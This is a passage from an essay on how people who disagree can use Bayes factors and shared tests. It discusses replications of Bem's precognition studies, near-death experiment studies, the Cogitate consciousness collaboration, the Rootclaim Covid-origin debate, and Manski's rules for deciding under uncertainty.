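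The method works only if people are willing to give their reasons, and the numbers can look more exact than they are. Tom could not really defend choosing 2 over 3 for the sighting, but he can say whether he means 2 or 200, which is often enough to show where he and Ruth disagree. They would also have found out if nothing could change Ruth's mind about what she saw.

### Four attempts at exchange

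Scientists and others have tried something similar with real disputes.

#### Precognition

In *Feeling the Future* (2011), the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments, with more than a thousand participants, on whether future events can influence people. In the first, 100 students saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one had a picture behind it. The computer randomly chose the picture's position after each guess. When the pictures were erotic, the students guessed right 53.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

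There were about 1,560 such guesses. Taken by itself, the result is roughly 19 times as probable if the true rate is 53 per cent as it is if the rate is 50 per cent. That ratio overstates the support for Bem's hypothesis, because the 53 per cent rate was chosen to fit the result. Pigliucci and Boudry thought parapsychologists still had the burden of repeating the finding, because backward causation is so improbable (a low prior) and because subtle errors could have produced the result (a fault in the laboratory).

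To deal with the suspicion of faults, the Transparent Psi Project (Kekecs et al., 2023) repeated Bem's first experiment using a design that a panel of believers and sceptics created together. The team registered the plan in advance, sent the data straight to a public archive as it came in, and had outside auditors check the work. Over 2,000 people made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures and were right 49.89 per cent of the time.

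How much this counts against precognition depends on the success rate it is supposed to produce:

| Predicted success rate | Factor by which the result favours chance |
|---|---|
| 53 per cent | More than 10³⁰ |
| 51 per cent | About 10,000 |
| 50.1 per cent | About 1.3 |

A believer who expected Bem's rate in this experiment has to give up that expectation, but one who expects a tiny effect has almost no reason to change their mind. The report left open the possibility that the ability might be very rare, very small or dependent on some unknown condition. However, a believer who now expects a rate of only 50.1 per cent can no longer use Bem's 53 per cent as evidence, because that result is hardly more likely with such a small effect than by chance alone. The sceptics had also made a concession by helping to choose a test that could have gone against them.

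#### Hidden images in hospitals

In the AWARE study, Sam Parnia and colleagues (2014) tested reports of leaving the body by installing shelves with images visible only from above. Fifteen hospitals in the United States, Britain and Austria recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests. The researchers interviewed 140 survivors, 101 of whom completed the more detailed interview. Nine had had near-death experiences, and two recalled seeing and hearing events during their resuscitation.

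Neither of the two patients who recalled seeing and hearing events during their cardiac arrest had been in a room with a shelf holding a hidden test image. Only 22 per cent of the arrests happened in areas with these shelves. The researchers judged one patient's description accurate, but he could have heard some of what he reported. Since neither patient could have seen an image, the image test has a Bayes factor of 1, which means it favours neither side.

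In the AWARE II study, Parnia and colleagues (2023) used a tablet to display images and headphones to play the names of fruits during resuscitation. Of 567 patients whose hearts had stopped in hospital, 53 survived and 28 gave interviews. Six of them described what the researchers called a transcendent experience of death. Nobody identified the image, and one person identified the fruits.

This result is only weak evidence. Suppose all six had left their bodies with the tablet in place, and each had a one in five chance of noticing the picture. The probability that none would notice it is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, so the result would count against their having left their bodies by a factor of about 4. Believers may say that a dying person would have more important things to look at than a tablet. A lower chance of noticing would make the factor smaller, but believers would then also have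 to expect few successes from this kind of test in future. The sceptic and the believer could usefully agree on the chance of noticing before the next study begins.

#### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium (2025) got supporters of two rival theories of consciousness to commit themselves in advance. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integrated structure, which its supporters expect to find mainly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known defender is Stanislas Dehaene, we are conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a large part. Both sides and a neutral team agreed on the experiments, on predictions that differed, and on what each outcome would mean.

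The team showed pictures to 256 people for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and measured their brain activity in three ways. According to the first theory, areas at the back of the brain should stay active and synchronised with each other for as long as a picture is visible. According to the second, the prefrontal cortex should respond briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears.

The results in *Nature* did not fully match either theory's predictions. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, but the team did not find the sustained synchronisation there that the first theory requires. The prefrontal cortex carried some information about what people saw, but less than the second theory's supporters expected, and there was generally no second response when the picture vanished.

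Neither side gave up its theory. But because both had agreed on the predictions beforehand, neither could dismiss the missing synchronisation or the missing response as irrelevant. They could still blame the instruments or revise the assumptions connecting their theories to the predictions. A dualist could also accept all of these results, because they concern only correlations.

#### The origin of Covid-19

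Rootclaim, a company that uses Bayesian calculations to judge disputed questions, concluded that the virus behind Covid-19 probably came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Its founder, Saar Wilf, bet $100,000 against Peter Miller, who thought the virus had passed to people from animals. They debated before two judges they had agreed on, and in February 2024 both judges decided for Miller.

The two sides agreed on many facts, including that many of the first known patients had links to the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. They disagreed about how likely those links would be if the virus had come from a laboratory elsewhere in the city. Miller argued that they would be an enormous coincidence. Rootclaim replied that a crowded market is a likely place for an outbreak to take hold and be noticed, wherever the virus came from.

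In a review of the debate, the writer Scott Alexander (2024) compared six people's final odds, including those of the debaters and the judges. The highest odds were about 10²³ times the lowest. Odds can diverge this much because Bayes factors multiply. If two people differ by a factor of 10 on each of eight pieces of evidence, their final odds differ by a factor of 100 million. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but many facts about one market in one month are related.

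Wilf accepted that Rootclaim had lost the bet, but the company kept its conclusion. The debate still showed which likelihoods mattered most, and information that exists or once existed could improve some of the estimates. In June 2025, an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak. The group had asked China for viral sequences from early patients and for details about market animals and laboratory safety, but China had not supplied them. The US Central Intelligence Agency had favoured a laboratory origin that January, with low confidence. This dispute may stay open because the parties lack evidence that they know they need.

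### When no test is available

No one has thought of an experiment that would decide whether matter exists outside all minds, or whether zombies are possible. If the arguments on each side are about equally good, Feldman's advice to suspend judgement applies. A person can follow this advice by neither believing nor disbelieving physicalism, even if they think it is 60 or 70 per cent likely to be true.

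People who suspend judgement can often agree on *conditional* conclusions, although Henderson complained that they may have nothing in common except suspending it. For example, a physicalist and a dualist could both accept that Smart's use of the razor succeeds if simplicity is a sign of truth in such matters and Mary learns no new fact. Both sides of the quota dispute might accept that if one group can have a moral claim against another, the argument about unfairness to individuals is not decisive.

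A conditional conclusion has some content, unlike "h or not-h", and people can see from it which question to take up next. But it does not help people who disagree about what follows from what, and it may postpone an argument without making it easier. For example, whether simplicity is a sign of truth is hardly an easier question than whether the mind is physical.

Some decisions have to be made before the dispute is settled, though. A doctor has to choose a treatment even if two theories of the disease fit the evidence equally well. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that she should not use Ockham's razor to pick one of the theories and then act as if it were true. He knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He adds that even the razor's defenders have not explained why choosing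 a theory by its simplicity should lead to good decisions.

Manski, an economist, recommends that people keep every theory they find credible and work out what each would imply. The result is often a range instead of a single number. Suppose three clinicians each have incomplete data on a treatment's survival rate. The first clinician's data put the rate between 40 and 70 per cent, the second's between 20 and 60, and the third's between 50 and 100. If it is credible that all three treat similar patients, the rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 per cent. People who would fill in the gaps in the data differently can all accept this range.

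Now compare this treatment, A, with another, B, whose survival rate could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent. Manski discusses three ways to choose between them:

- **Expected welfare.** Give each possibility a probability and choose the treatment with the better average. If every rate in each range is equally probable, the averages are 55 per cent for A and 60 for B, so the doctor chooses B.
- **Maximin.** Choose the treatment whose worst case is better. That is A, since 50 per cent is better than 30.
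- **Minimax regret.** Choose the treatment that could fall least far short of the other. A could turn out to be 90 − 50 = 40 points worse than B, while B could be at most 60 − 30 = 30 points worse than A. So the doctor chooses B.

Someone who plans for a whole population can also divide it between the treatments. If 4/7 of the patients get B and 3/7 get A, the greatest possible loss is about 17 points whichever treatment is better (3/7 × 40 if B is better, 4/7 × 30 if A is). Giving everyone the same treatment risks a larger loss, up to 30 points with B or 40 with A.

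The three rules disagree here, and Manski does not claim that any of them finds the best choice. He says that if nobody knows which treatment is better, one can call a choice "reasonable" but not optimal. A doctor who accepted one theory and rejected the other could call her choice optimal, but the claim would be fragile.

Manski's approach requires the doctor to decide which theories are credible. Somebody could propose that treatment A summons gremlins who will kill every patient next year. If that theory stays on the list, A's worst case is that every patient dies, and maximin favours B. Manski would leave the theory out because he wants the list to combine plausible theory with the available data. But the data so far fit the gremlin theory too, so the doctor needs another reason to exclude it, which Swinburne would say is simplicity.

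Manski could reply that excluding a wild theory is much easier than choosing between two serious ones, and that people who disagree about simplicity can usually still exclude the wild ones. That seems right about gremlins. His answer is less clear for a theory that one expert takes seriously and another finds absurd. The two experts could work out the best treatment with and without the theory. If it is the same, they can treat the patient without settling their disagreement about the theory.
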